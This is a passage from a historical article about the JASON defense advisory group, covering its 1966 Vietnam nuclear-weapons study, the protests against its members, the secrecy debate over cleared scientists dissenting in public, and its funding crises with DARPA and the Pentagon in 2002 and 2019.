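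Smaller bombs could contaminate a single trail without this danger, but the North Vietnamese could build a path around the crater or cover the ground with two feet of earth. According to the report, a lasting fallout barrier was not feasible with any reasonable number of bombs. Palladium says keeping a barrier radioactive would have taken thousands of bombs a year, but the report's figure of 3,000 was for attacks on supply lines.

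### What if the enemy had them too?

American forces were much better nuclear targets than their enemies. Most were on 14 large bases, which contained about 70 areas packed with troops, aircraft or supplies. The Viet Cong could already get close to almost any of these bases on foot. Dyson and colleagues wrote that American fighting power in Vietnam would be "essentially annihilated" if the Viet Cong could deliver about 100 weapons of 10 kilotons each in a coordinated attack.

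The Viet Cong would have had to get nuclear weapons from the Soviet Union, because China had too few. The known Soviet battlefield weapons were too heavy for guerrillas, but Dyson and colleagues thought the Soviets could build a nuclear mortar that could be taken apart and carried. Porters could then bring 50 to 100 weapons down the Ho Chi Minh Trail in several months. Even a smaller attack, with one explosion at each of three bases, would kill perhaps 5,000 Americans, about as many casualties as the war was causing in a year.

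The ways to reduce the danger had drawbacks. Splitting a large base into ten smaller ones with the same total area would roughly triple the perimeter that troops had to guard. Blast shelters for 500,000 men to sleep in would cost about $250 million, which was affordable, but building them would warn the enemy that the United States expected nuclear weapons to be used.

This part of the argument depended on whether Moscow would supply the weapons, which the four physicists and chemists could not predict. They thought Soviet leaders would be under strong pressure to respond, partly because China was competing with them to lead the communist world, but admitted that fear of a general war might deter Moscow. They also warned that guerrillas in other countries would learn from any successful attack and try to get nuclear weapons too.

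### Did the report end talk of nuclear use?

In *What is JASON?*, Weinberg admitted that the conclusions "were pretty much what we expected from the beginning". He said his ethical objections would have kept him from helping to write the report if he had expected different conclusions. He and others had been appalled by the idea of using nuclear weapons, but they left ethics out of the report so that readers would not doubt their impartiality.

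The Pentagon therefore received a technical report without knowing that at least one author would not have worked on it if he had expected it to favor nuclear weapons. That is a good reason to read the report skeptically, although Weinberg maintained that the analysis was honest. The report did acknowledge that nuclear weapons would destroy airfields and defeat a massed Chinese invasion, and it showed most of its calculations.

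The nuclear study's influence is harder to judge. When Deitchman returned to the Pentagon in the fall of 1966, he heard no more talk of using nuclear weapons in Vietnam, and he inferred that McNamara had put a stop to it. Yet he could not remember anyone mentioning the study when the Jasons briefed McNamara. In February 1968, as his interviewer, Peter Hayes, pointed out, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs asked for a study of nuclear options at Khe Sanh, so the talk had either resumed within 18 months or never stopped.

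Gordon MacDonald, a Jason who was IDA's executive vice president at the time, went further than Deitchman, recalling three decades later that the report had a major effect on Johnson and McNamara. Other people who should have noticed such an effect did not. Lewis, JASON's chairman, told Hayes that the nuclear study was no big deal. Harold Brown, who had been the Pentagon's head of research, did not recall any briefing on it. Dyson remembered no official reaction, and Weinberg never found out whether the report had mattered.

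The report probably gave officials more reasons to reject nuclear weapons, which they were already unlikely to use. Tannenwald, in *The Nuclear Taboo*, found it remarkable how little serious thought American leaders gave to using them in Vietnam. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, later recalled that fear of Soviet or Chinese nuclear reprisals had very little to do with it. Bundy left the White House early in 1966, before the study began, so he was a better witness to the earlier years. If he was right, the risk of reprisals, the report's most alarming argument, was not what had kept the United States from using nuclear weapons.

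### Judging a plan and designing one

In 1966 the Jasons did better at judging other people's plans than at designing their own. They could show that bombing or nuclear weapons would not close the trail by finding one problem the planners could not get around, such as how quickly the North Vietnamese could repair a road. Their barrier would work only if the mines, sensors, aircraft and operators all performed well while the enemy looked for ways to defeat them.

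The barrier was nevertheless the idea McNamara most wanted to discuss, because it gave him something to do. The negative finding about the bombing left him with the same war and one less way to fight it. The Jasons had given him an honest estimate of the barrier's chances, but once he accepted the design, they could not make him wait until it was ready or use it in place of the bombing.

### Exposure and protest

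The public learned about the barrier study in 1971, when newspapers published parts of the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war. Activists now had evidence that well-known university physicists had helped design the system, which the activists called the automated battlefield. Science for the People (1972), an organization of radical scientists, argued that the system let the United States continue devastating Indochina while keeping American casualties low.

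The nuclear report also caused trouble, because its title and authors had become public while its contents were still secret. People in France and Italy saw Dyson's name on a study of tactical nuclear weapons in Southeast Asia and assumed he had recommended using them. Weinberg could not tell them that he had written it to argue against using the weapons.

In June 1972, Gell-Mann went to the Collège de France in Paris to lecture on particle physics. The audience asked about his work for the Pentagon, and he said, "I am not free to answer." According to Science for the People, young French scientists then chased him out. At a physics meeting in Trieste, Italy, that September, 300 people denounced Weinberg, Wigner, Wheeler, Townes and another physicist, Elliott Montroll, as war criminals. Wigner told them he was flattered. When the organizers moved the meeting to a suburb, 100 riot police kept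 the protesters away.

Not all physicists agreed with the protesters. About 60 scientists, nearly everyone at a summer school in Varenna, Italy, signed a statement condemning colleagues who had willingly helped wage the war. When activists circulated the same statement at a large physics conference in the United States, only 21 of more than 700 people signed, most of them Europeans. Some Americans may have agreed but been reluctant to condemn colleagues by name, since the statement mentioned JASON.

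At Columbia University, 49 faculty members signed a petition telling the Jasons there to leave either JASON or the university, according to Palladium. Demonstrators went to members' homes and called them baby killers. Someone set fire to MacDonald's garage, and someone else painted "war criminal" on the street outside another Jason's house. Dyson recalled that Drell was also harassed. The protesters made little distinction between Jasons who had designed the barrier and those who had opposed the war or stayed away from it, and secrecy made it hard to tell them apart.

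Many Jasons quietly left, and JASON recruited few replacements. Dyson remembered discussing the departures with the astrophysicist Edwin Salpeter, who resigned because he no longer wanted any association with the government, regardless of what JASON had done about the barrier. Weinberg and the physicist Francis Low also resigned, according to Dyson's interviewer in Web of Stories. Dyson respected their decision but stayed. Working for Britain's Bomber Command during the Second World War had taught him that the worse a government behaved, the more he needed to talk to it.

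## Can scientists with clearances dissent in public?

A scientist with a security clearance learns enough about secret programs to criticize them well, but promises to keep the secrets. Some Jasons openly opposed weapons the Pentagon wanted, and the government kept asking at least one of them for advice. They could dissent most easily using public facts. When an objection depended on secret evidence, the public might hear of it only after a leak.

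Much of the record of what Jasons said about this bargain comes from people who wanted them to quit. In 1972 a group of antiwar scientists in Berkeley interviewed Watson, Townes, Goldberger and Donald Glaser, a Nobel laureate who had joined JASON around 1960. *Science Against the People* (Brown, Brown and colleagues, 1972) includes summaries of the interviews and a long argument against JASON. The group had sent drafts to all four men, and it used a number of the comments that Glaser and Goldberger returned. Watson complained that he had agreed only to listen. Townes wrote that few sentences were free of substantial error, but he named no errors when the group asked him to point them out. The summaries of Watson and Townes therefore need more caution than those of Glaser and Goldberger, which are fairly safe to use.

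### What a cleared scientist can say

According to the disputed summary, Townes thought an adviser worked privately for the official who had asked for advice, and had to keep that advice secret even if the official ignored it. That secrecy goes well beyond protecting weapon designs. A scientist who tells a newspaper that he advised against a missile may reveal nothing about how the missile works, but he embarrasses the official, who may not ask him again. Watson was stricter and refused to discuss even JASON projects that newspapers had already described.

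Officials sometimes checked a scientist's words before he could make them public, a practice called pre-publication review. Around 1970 Brueckner, one of JASON's founders, worked on laser fusion, which uses lasers to crush a pellet of fuel until its atomic nuclei fuse. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the nuclear weapons program, classified the work. Bialek (2023), in *Keith Brueckner (1924–2014). A biographical memoir*, reports that Brueckner at first had to write out his seminars in full, knowing that an FBI agent would follow along to make sure he kept to the script. A speaker held to a script can't think aloud in response to questions, which is how colleagues often find mistakes. Secrecy also hid other people's work from Brueckner, who in 1975 still could not tell how much of his work scientists at the government's laboratories had done independently.

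Getting secret science released can take years, even when it has obvious peaceful uses. In the early 1980s, JASON contributed to adaptive optics, a method of correcting the distortion that the atmosphere causes in telescope images. The work was for President Reagan's missile defense program, and the government kept it secret until 1991, according to Times Higher Education's *Fairweather fixers of US war machine* (2006), a review of Finkbeiner's book. Claire Max, an astrophysicist and the first woman in JASON, had lobbied for its release, which she could do because, unlike most astronomers, she knew about the work. Dyson thought the secrecy had held the field back by ten years.

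### The argument for staying inside

Brown and colleagues complained that whenever insiders and outsiders disagreed, someone would say that only the insiders knew the facts. That was often a fair point, because an outsider judging a secret weapon may not know its range or whether it passed its tests.

Insiders can also catch errors that nobody else could. The Jasons Finkbeiner wrote about saw this as their niche, because government scientists who do secret work in small, isolated groups may lose touch with reality.

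Glaser said he and his colleagues had hoped to talk the Pentagon out of weapons that would waste money or speed up the arms race. Goldberger thought experience inside JASON had made its members the most effective public opponents of Safeguard, the government's planned missile defense system, because their credentials made them credible. But when the interviewers asked why JASON had failed to stop missiles with multiple warheads, he called its advice "a one percent effect". With a military budget of about $80 billion a year, even a small influence might be worth a few weeks of members' time each summer.

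Palladium argues that officials listened to the Jasons because the scientists left decisions to politicians. It contrasts them with the physicist Leo Szilard, whom politicians repeatedly pushed aside because they saw him as a threat to their role. But being heard did not guarantee results. McNamara listened to JASON on the bombing of North Vietnam, and the bombing continued for two more years.

Some Jasons also said that military research would go on without them, according to Science for the People's *Hasten, Jason, Guard the Nation*. This is probably true, but a scientist could use it to justify working on almost anything. It is a good reason only if his participation improves the research. Glaser argued that smart scientists make better weapons than dumb ones. Brown and colleagues replied that this was a strange reason to help a military whose aims in Vietnam many Jasons considered wrong.

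Drell, who met the activists in October 1972, liked having critics both inside and outside the government. When he told them to look at the record, they answered that they could see about one percent of it. His division of labor depends on outsiders trusting that the insiders do criticize, and the Jasons could show the activists very little evidence that they did.

### What secrecy hides

JASON's 1966 study of the bombing is the clearest example. Apart from McNamara, only General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, received copies. Congress kept funding the bombing without knowing that eminent scientists had told the Pentagon it was not working. The public found out nearly five years later, long after the campaign had ended.

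The Pentagon could meanwhile take credit for having independent advisers. In May 1969 John Foster, its head of research, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the country's technical superiority rested on bringing together "essentially independent" people from government, industry and universities to work on its hardest problems. Foster may well have believed this, but the senators could not check how often the Pentagon had rejected such people's advice.

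Secrecy can also hide advisers who want a program to grow. The office that built the sensors for Vietnam had expected to close in 1971, and Congress had agreed, but the Pentagon renamed it and told it to develop sensors for use around the world. The advisers' part in this came out because Representative Jamie Whitten asked General John Deane, the office's director, who had changed the plan. Deane said that members of the office's scientific advisory committee had persuaded Foster to reconsider, and he named six, including Garwin, Lewis and a third Jason, David Caldwell. The scientists had helped to reverse a decision that Congress had endorsed, though they may have had good reasons, since the sensors had proved useful to troops on the ground.

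Brown and colleagues thought secrecy was only part of the problem. They argued that insiders criticized the means of a policy but not its ends. JASON told the Pentagon that the bombing was failing, not that it was wrong to kill Vietnamese civilians. Goldberger's interview supports their argument. He led the group that gave McNamara a technical report, but he said that by the time of the 1966 study he considered the American role in the war completely immoral, and that the failure of the bombing had been obvious from the start.

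An insider could answer that officials would have stopped listening to a moral protest. According to the disputed summary of his interview, Townes said that the administration rejected the bombing study because parts of it came "from the depth of the heart" instead of objective analysis. He preferred a later, more careful study by the President's Science Advisory Committee, a small group of scientists who reported directly to the president. Johnson received it a few months before he stopped the bombing in 1968, but he had many other reasons to stop by then, so the timing does not show that the study persuaded him.

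Townes also said he personally opposed President Nixon's bombing of North Vietnam but would not say so publicly because he was not well informed about the technical details. If the summary is accurate, his standard would keep nearly everyone quiet, because people without clearances can't know the details and people who know them have promised not to discuss them. Requiring technical knowledge is sensible when the question is whether a laser-guided bomb will hit its target, but it is a poor rule for deciding whether to oppose a war.

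### Afraid to lose the clearance

Glaser had come to think of the 1966 study as "a con job". He said the government had used the scientists' technical skills but had not listened to them. He had done no work for JASON since, but had not officially resigned because he wanted to keep his clearance in case he returned to government service.

Glaser's clearance did not stop him from saying all this to activists who he knew might print it. But his name stayed for six years on the membership list of a group he had effectively left, and anyone who saw that list would have counted him as a supporter. The critics themselves did, naming him among the "war professors" on a European poster that Weinrub (1972) reprinted for American readers in *European Confrontation Spoils Jason's Summer Vacation*.

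Goldberger called working at high levels of government "very seductive". Brown and colleagues went further and concluded that the Jasons' real motive was to be close to power. They had no way to prove this, and people usually have several motives. Still, Glaser valued his access even after he stopped believing it gave him any influence over the war.

Several Jasons told the interviewers that each scientist had to follow his own conscience. Brown and colleagues replied that following one's conscience requires arguing with other people, which secrecy prevented. They wanted the Jasons to answer to other scientists, their universities and the public. In practice, this meant the Jasons should stop working for the Pentagon and reveal what they knew, as Daniel Ellsberg had done when he leaked the Pentagon Papers.

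This remedy would suit someone who wants the American military to have no secrets. A reader who thinks some secrets are legitimate might accept the complaint but ask for less, such as a public list of members and the subjects they study. JASON's chairman, Harold Lewis, refused even to correct the activists' list of members. He wrote that one family had received anonymous phone calls threatening its children's lives. Martin Brown and Charles Schwartz, the Berkeley physicist who had once worked at IDA, answered that their group did not advocate threats, but that it was absurd to compare the calls with the killing in Vietnam. Lewis still had a point, because public accountability is harder to argue for when it puts members' children in danger.

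### Missile defense and the supersonic airliner

When critics doubted that an insider could speak freely, Jasons often mentioned Richard Garwin. In 1968 Garwin and Bethe criticized the Pentagon's missile defense plans in *Scientific American*. York and Panofsky were also prominent in the public debate that year and the next. Afterwards, the government appointed Garwin to a second term on the President's Science Advisory Committee.

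Missile defense was a good subject for open dissent because some of its worst problems involved no secrets. The difficulty of telling decoys from warheads, for instance, follows from ordinary physics. A clearance still helped because it assured readers that the authors knew of no secret solution, or at least that they could have heard of one if it existed.

Brown and colleagues had another explanation for Garwin's reappointment: his secret work was so valuable that officials put up with his occasional public criticism. He had joined JASON's steering committee in 1967, and in early 1968 he visited Vietnam with a small team of technical experts, apparently to help with the sensors. The physicist Luis Alvarez, also a government adviser, described him as one of the brightest and most knowledgeable people in the business. Garwin's value to officials limits what his case can prove, though it does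 not make his dissent any less sincere. They might not have tolerated criticism from someone they could easily replace, and scientists who kept quiet for fear of losing their place left no record.

The president's advisers wrote a report criticizing the supersonic airliner, which the government wanted to help build, and the White House kept it secret. According to Brown and colleagues, Garwin "apparently" knew of the report and leaked information to some members of Congress, which eventually forced the White House to release it. They gave no source, so this is weak evidence that he leaked anything.

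An adviser can use his own calculations to oppose an airliner and still keep his promise to the president. If he reveals a confidential report's findings, the president may stop asking for candid reports. But Congress was being asked to pay for the airliner, and the report could help it decide. Hiding the airliner's faults from the public also wouldn't make anyone safer, since it wasn't a weapon.

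Some Jasons used outside organizations to press for disclosure. As chairman of the Federation of American Scientists, Goldberger asked the administration for a full account of its attempts to use weather modification as a weapon. Brown and colleagues agreed with him and asked whether he would support the same disclosure about the electronic battlefield that JASON had helped design. They did not report an answer.

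### Brueckner's advice and dissent

Brueckner tried to keep advising while opposing the policies his advice might serve. In 1961 he took leave from the University of California, San Diego, to become a vice president of IDA. He quarreled with its governing board and was disappointed when Richard Bissell, who had led the CIA's planning for the failed invasion of Cuba, became its president. In 1963 he returned to the university and stepped away from JASON, though he kept consulting for the government.

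He had already criticized military funding while at IDA. In a 1962 lecture at Georgetown University, he said that massive support for military research was drawing scientists away from fundamental problems and making teaching in high schools and small colleges less attractive.

In May 1970, after American troops entered Cambodia, students in San Diego occupied buildings and singled him out for his defense work. He replied in the campus newspaper that the United States should leave Southeast Asia immediately, that the government should move research money from the defense agencies to the National Science Foundation, and that the University of California should stop managing the nuclear weapons laboratories. He also thought that the rapid growth of science on his campus, which he had done much to bring about, had held back the humanities and arts. The next year, he and his wife hosted an antiwar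 fundraiser with the activist David Harris and the actors Jane Fonda and Donald Sutherland.

Bialek, who was Brueckner's son-in-law, writes that Brueckner never stopped believing that policymakers needed the best scientific advice, however strongly he opposed their policies. None of Brueckner's four public positions required secret information. A scientist with a clearance could therefore oppose a war, give money to its opponents or tell his university to give up its weapons laboratories, but he could not use secret evidence to explain why.

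Brueckner was less enthusiastic about secret work when a younger relative, Bialek, asked about it. In 1983 Bialek had a chance to spend time at a weapons laboratory, and Brueckner told him not to go if he could do without the money, because it would take time away from problems Bialek himself found important.

### Investigating from outside

Scientists without clearances sometimes found out a good deal on their own. *JASON in Europe* (Ienna and Turchetti, 2023) contrasts JASON's advice "from above" with independent investigation "from below". Its main example of investigation from below is the unofficial tribunal on American war crimes that the philosopher Bertrand Russell set up in 1966.

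Two physicists, Jean-Pierre Vigier of France and Marcello Cini of Italy, helped the tribunal study the weapons used in Vietnam. They examined how fragmentation bombs scattered steel pellets and concluded that the bombs could do little damage to concrete or steel and were designed mainly to kill people. The tribunal also used an Air Force manual that discussed the psychological and social effects of bombing on civilians. The American government was denying at the time that it used cluster bombs, so the findings bore on a question of fact.

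The tribunal later found the United States guilty of genocide. Some scholars have called its verdicts biased and doubted that it could inform official decisions. Vigier and Cini could study bombs that had already fallen because these left fragments and wounded people behind. Unlike JASON's members, they could not have examined a weapon still being designed, when it is easiest to stop.

Cini and other European physicists also tried to make the Jasons answer in public. He helped write the antiwar statement that scientists signed at Varenna in August 1972, declaring that they could no longer separate their views on the war from their professional work. The signers included the presidents of the European and Italian physical societies, so the critics were not all young radicals. Supporters were to send their signatures to an address in Trieste, where the next confrontation took place in September.

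Protesters who disrupted lectures got few answers. At a summer school in Corsica, 20 of the 30 students signed a protest against American scientists' work for JASON, and some demanded that Drell denounce the group before he lectured. Drell walked out, and the director closed the school a week early. Ienna and Turchetti write that protests prevented the Trieste symposium from taking place. That seems wrong, since Europhysics News' *Physicist's Conception of Nature* (1972) reported that about 150 physicists had spent a week there on lectures and discussions.

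A letter worked better. The magazine *Physics Today* declined to print the Varenna statement but invited its supporters to write to the editor. Cini and four colleagues wrote that JASON's work on arms control did not excuse its part in the war, and that its influence on American policy was an illusion. Drell dismissed the accusations as a demand for "political and moral purification". Dyson thought the letter more reasoned than earlier attacks and gave a reasoned reply, saying that his only advice had been against using nuclear weapons and that he was proud of it.

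Others replied privately. Goldberger blamed the military for adding the barrier to the bombing instead of replacing it. Salpeter wrote that working with the military was always a dilemma for a scientist devoted to peace, but that JASON had hoped its advice would help avoid nuclear war. Bethe pointed to his work on a test ban since 1958. These are reasons for having tried to help, but the critics mainly objected to the results. Neither side changed its mind. However, the protesters could fairly claim that the magazine might never have published the argument if they had not interrupted the lectures.

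### Why Britain has no JASON

Britain tried for years to create its own JASON, with help from the American group's leaders, but British physicists were not interested, according to Palladium. Wheeler and MacDonald were among those who tried to set one up. Finkbeiner suggested that the best European scientists were more likely than Americans to look down on applied science. Graham Farmelo, who reviewed her book for Times Higher Education, found this implausible.

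Money may explain more. Palladium notes that in 1964 the Defense Department provided over 20 percent of the budget of the California Institute of Technology, which was only the department's fifteenth-largest recipient. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology received twelve times as much. American physicists were used to working with the military, and many depended on its funding, so they had more reason than their British colleagues to see a summer of defense work as an ordinary part of the job.

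British scientific institutions were also wary of political subjects. In 1986 the arms control committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, which Panofsky chaired, looked for European partners. Gottstein (2011), in *The Amaldi Conferences. Their Past and Their Potential Future*, recalls that Britain's Royal Society apparently said at first that it had no mandate for such questions. By the summer of 1987 the Society had asked three Fellows to study the proposal. They considered forming a group of about twenty people to work quietly on strictly scientific problems, such as verifying limits on chemical weapons.

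One of the three, William Hawthorne, had done research that led to the first British jet engine, and another advised the defense minister, so they are unlikely to have looked down on applied work. But this was a plan for talks between academies, and it came long after JASON's founding. It shows that caution about politics was one obstacle in Britain, but not that it was the reason Wheeler and MacDonald failed.

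In 2009 the British government recruited 11 academics to work on scientific problems in defense, according to Physics Today's *UK sets up defense advisory group* (2009). Their first task was to find better ways of detecting radioactive material at ports. The chief scientific advisers to the government and the Ministry of Defence assembled the group. It is probably the one Finkbeiner calls the Blackett Group and describes as one of JASON's closest counterparts. She notes that the sponsors of such groups help choose the members, who typically leave after a few years. A ministry that disliked a member's public criticism could wait for the member's term to end.

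## Who pays for JASON, and what happens when a sponsor objects?

Agencies pay for each study they request from JASON. Most of the money passes through a contract held by a single office, usually in the Pentagon. In 2002 and again in 2019, the office holding that contract stopped supporting JASON, and the group nearly closed even though other agencies still wanted its advice.

### How the money reaches JASON

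The umbrella contract between the Pentagon and MITRE caps total spending over several years, but an agency must place a task order to buy a study. Aftergood says JASON's customers include the CIA, the Census Bureau, the Department of Health and Human Services and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs the country's spy satellites.

This arrangement lets small customers such as the Census Bureau commission a study without negotiating a contract from scratch. But if the Pentagon office lets the umbrella contract lapse, the bureau has no ready way to pay JASON, even if it has the money.

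In 2011, about 60 percent of JASON's questions came from the Department of Energy, the Pentagon's research office and the intelligence agencies, according to Finkbeiner. The rest came from a changing group of customers. One of them, the Department of Homeland Security, asked how to detect radioactive material on cargo ships.

JASON cost about $7 million a year in 2019 and produced 12 to 15 reports, according to *JASON and the Bureaucrats*, an article by POGO, a group that investigates government waste. That is roughly half a million dollars a report, though prices vary widely. Peter Zimmerman, a former State Department arms control official, said he once paid only $20,000 for a review of a proposed bomb.

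Much of the money goes to costs that the studies share, such as secure offices, security staff and travel. Suppose, for illustration, that these total $3 million a year. If 15 sponsors each commission one study, each sponsor's share is $200,000. If only one sponsor remains, it has to pay the whole $3 million or find its advice elsewhere. JASON therefore needs a fairly large number of sponsors to be affordable for any of them.

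### IDA, SRI and MITRE

Three non-profit organizations have managed JASON. IDA managed it from the beginning until SRI, originally the Stanford Research Institute, took over in the early 1970s. MITRE, which runs several research centers for the government, replaced SRI in the early 1980s.

The reasons for these moves are unclear. JASON left IDA after the yearly arguments over topics that Flax described, and while antiwar protesters were harassing its members. Either might have made IDA glad to see the group go, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. The reason for the move from SRI to MITRE is even less clear.

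JASON survived both changes because its contractor is fairly easy to replace. Another organization can provide offices, bookkeeping and security staff while the members stay the same. Losing the government office that holds the contract has been much more dangerous.

### DARPA's three candidates

DARPA, formerly ARPA, paid for much of JASON's work for more than 40 years. Late in 2001, it insisted that JASON admit two Silicon Valley executives and an engineer from the Washington area. A member told Puzzanghera (2002), in *Pentagon alienating elite science advisers*, that one executive came from an Internet company and the other from a computer firm, but the Jasons declined to name any of the three.

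JASON answered that the candidates did not meet its standards. Members were supposed to have done significant research, hold tenure at a research university and be willing to give up much of the summer. The tenure requirement would have excluded almost everyone in Silicon Valley, but JASON had not always insisted on it, since Garwin spent most of his career at IBM. The refusal probably had more to do with the candidates' research records, or with who had picked them, than with tenure. Outsiders can't judge the records without knowing the candidates' names.

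DARPA then reminded JASON that it provided nearly half the group's budget and was the channel for the rest. If JASON didn't accept the three, it would lose both DARPA's money and the channel for its other funding. JASON refused, and DARPA canceled the contract.

Finkbeiner describes DARPA's share of JASON's budget as "nearly half." The Nautilus Institute's *Essentially Annihilated* gives the annual budget as $1.5 million from the Defense Department and $2.25 million from the Energy Department and other agencies, which would make DARPA's share about 40 percent. Losing the channel was a greater threat than losing DARPA's own money, because it also cut JASON off from the other 60 percent.

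DARPA's spokeswoman, Jan Walker, gave a different reason for the break. She said JASON had been very valuable on Cold War problems such as detecting submarines, but had chosen to stay with physics when DARPA needed help with information technology. Steven Block, a Stanford biophysicist and a Jason, replied that nearly 40 percent of the members had doctorates in fields other than physics, and that JASON had written ten reports on biology between 1997 and 2001.

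Block's figures do not fully refute Walker's point, since they imply that more than 60 percent of the members were still physicists by training, and reports on biology were little use to an agency that wanted advice on computing. But DARPA could have asked for more computer scientists and let JASON choose them. By insisting on particular people, it gave the Jasons good reason to suspect that it wanted control. Several said DARPA was trying to influence the group's agenda, according to Physics Today's *JASON Courts New Sponsor after DARPA Cancels Contract* (2002).

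Congressional staff told Physics Today that DARPA's demand was widely viewed as political. JASON's findings on missile defense and nuclear testing conflicted with the Bush administration's positions. However, John Marburger, President Bush's science adviser, publicly praised the group, so any hostility did not extend to the whole administration. DARPA's director, Tony Tether, declined to comment, so most of what outsiders know about the quarrel comes from JASON's side.

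### Rescue from above

Representative Rush Holt of New Jersey, a physicist, wrote to leaders of the House defense committees on March 26, 2002, asking them to reinstate JASON. He defended the group's right to choose its own members and warned that its spring meeting depended on a decision by April 1. The letter is reprinted in AIP's *Rep. Holt Expresses Concern Over DOD Decision to Disband JASON* (2002).

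Meanwhile, people up and down the defense hierarchy were calling and emailing one another. The office of the Secretary of Defense sent a polite note asking the Pentagon's research and engineering office, which oversees DARPA, whether it made sense to keep JASON. The research office thought it did and agreed to hold the contract itself.

JASON's new contract, signed on May 10, was worth $3.3 million and ran to the end of the year, with MITRE still as manager, according to Physics Today's *JASON Back in Business with New Defense Contract* (2002). Steven Koonin, JASON's chairman, had expected the research office to provide somewhat less than $1.5 million. The larger sum probably included money from other agencies, which could now pay JASON again.

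JASON got the contract about a month before its summer session, when it had about 15 studies to do. The dispute had already delayed some projects, including work on counterterrorism. JASON had kept control of its membership, but it still depended on one Pentagon office to connect it with its other sponsors.

DARPA may eventually have sponsored JASON again. In 2019 it refused to release *Counterspace*, an unclassified JASON report from 2016, according to FAS. DARPA probably wouldn't have been the agency making that decision unless it had sponsored the study or had some part in it.

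### The contract runs out

The research office sponsored JASON for 17 years. In November 2018 it began arranging the next five-year umbrella contract. It asked for bids and planned to announce a winner in mid-March, an official told Aftergood. On March 28, 2019, just before the old contract expired, the Pentagon canceled the competition.

The Pentagon told MITRE in a letter that the research office had expected to need several studies but now needed only one. Another umbrella contract therefore "does not make economic sense at this time", according to the letter, which Defense One quoted in *The Pentagon Is Killing a Key Independent-Research Program*. MITRE said it was ending its support for JASON as the letter instructed. The last order paying for JASON's management would expire on April 30.

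Pentagon spokeswoman Heather Babb said the research office had not terminated its contract with MITRE, which was accurate because the contract had expired. But other agencies could no longer use it to order studies, and a person familiar with the program told Defense One that one study a year could not keep JASON going.

Other parts of the government seem to have had no warning. On April 9, Representative Jim Cooper, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for nuclear weapons, asked Lisa Gordon-Hagerty, the head of NNSA, whether she knew about the decision. She said she knew the Pentagon had taken some action and had asked her staff to find out more. Russell Hemley, JASON's chairman and a co-author of the plutonium study, was also surprised.

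NNSA had studies under way with JASON, including one on plutonium. On April 25 it announced that it would hire MITRE to run the program until January 31, 2020, according to Defense News' *Nuclear weapons agency moves to save Jason advisory group* (2019). NNSA awarded the contract on June 6, more than five weeks after the Pentagon's last order expired. In April it was unclear how MITRE would pay for JASON during that gap. The eight-month contract was worth $5 million and covered three studies, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 23 No. 23*.

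Members of Congress wanted a permanent solution. On May 3, Foster (2019) and other lawmakers from both parties and both houses wrote to Patrick Shanahan, the acting Secretary of Defense. They asked why the Pentagon had dropped the contract and what evidence it had that buying single studies would be cheaper or produce better work. They also asked whether two assessments Congress had ordered from JASON, one on plutonium and one on electronic warfare, would still be delivered on time.

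### Retaliation or indifference?

The Pentagon reasonably argued that its research office had little reason to manage a contract mostly for other agencies if it wanted only one study itself. Babb told Defense News that the department remained committed to independent technical advice and might still hire JASON for single studies.

Some people outside the Pentagon also doubted that JASON was worth protecting. Loren DeJonge Schulman, a former Pentagon and National Security Council official, thought someone should find out who used JASON's work and whether policymakers could understand it. A former intelligence official recalled seeing only one JASON study in more than ten years, and said its findings "didn't really represent reality". One study is too few to judge JASON by, but the fact that the official saw no others suggests that its work may not have been widely read in intelligence.

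The cost argument is weaker. JASON cost about $7 million a year, or 0.001 percent of the Pentagon's $700 billion budget. The Pentagon would have saved even less than that, because other agencies paid for many of the studies. The research office might have saved some shared costs and staff time, but it could have asked the other agencies to cover these before letting the contract lapse.

The research office needed only one study, and Babb said it might be about electronic warfare, the subject of one of the assessments Congress had ordered. If so, the office may not have wanted any JASON studies of its own that year.

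Aftergood suspected that the Pentagon was tired of bad news. In WAMC's *After Pentagon Ends Contract, Top-Secret Scientists Group Vows To Carry On*, he called JASON's advice "the opposite of cheerleading" and suggested that the department no longer wanted to pay for it. Gizmodo's *Pentagon Pulls Funding for Team of Academics* went further and treated the decision as part of the Trump administration's campaign against independent scientists. The Navy had recently abolished its research advisory committee, which made the suspicion easier to believe.

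But nobody produced a document or a witness showing that a JASON report had angered the research office. Hemley, who had as much reason to complain as anyone, declined to accuse the administration of bias. The former intelligence official thought people were connecting unrelated events.

The Pentagon had spent months preparing a new contract, so the late cancellation suggests that someone changed the plan suddenly. The research office also refused to discuss the matter with Aftergood, which didn't ease suspicion. But indifference would explain the decision about as well as retaliation, since an office that didn't value JASON's work would have had little reason to keep the contract going for everyone else.

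### A sponsor required by law

Aftergood thought it would be pointless to make an indifferent office keep JASON, and suggested that the group find another sponsor. Congress took a similar approach. The House had included a provision on JASON in its version of the annual defense bill, and the Senate agreed to the provision with amendments in December 2019. The final text is in U.S. Congress' *Advisory Role of JASON Scientific Advisory Group* (2019).

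Congress gave responsibility for JASON to the Pentagon's acquisition and sustainment office, which buys and maintains weapons. That office had 120 days to seek an arrangement that other agencies could also use. Any agency ordering a study would pay the study's full cost and a proportional share of the overhead. This addressed the Pentagon's most reasonable complaint, that one office should not have to pay for running a service that others used.

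Congress also made it harder to drop JASON without warning. To terminate the arrangement, the Secretary of Defense has to notify the congressional defense committees and then wait 180 days. The Secretary also has to send them a report on JASON's studies and costs over the previous four years, explaining where the government could get comparable advice and what it would cost.

The bill became law on December 20, 2019, so the 120-day period ended in April 2020, but MITRE's new contract with the Pentagon did not begin until February 2021. The law only told the Pentagon to "seek" an arrangement by the deadline, so the delay did not necessarily break it.

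NNSA filled the gap by extending its support for up to a year while the Pentagon worked on restoring the old arrangement, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA Renews JASON Contract*. NNSA's contract with MITRE ran until March 2021 and cost $12 million, according to Federal Compass' *Contract Award to MITRE Corporation for Program Management and Logistic Support*.

This left JASON in the awkward position of depending, for almost two years, on the agency whose plutonium work it was reviewing. During that time it wrote the 2019 letter urging new pit production, as NNSA wanted. There is no evidence that the rescue affected the advice, and JASON criticized NNSA's laboratories in the same letter. But losing NNSA would have been harder on the Jasons than losing DARPA had been.

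### Why JASON survived

Having several customers helped JASON most in 2019, when NNSA needed its studies, could pay for them and could sign its own contract with MITRE. In 2002, other agencies had provided most of the budget, but JASON still needed a new Pentagon office to collect their money. A sponsor could save the group only if it was able and willing to hold the contract.

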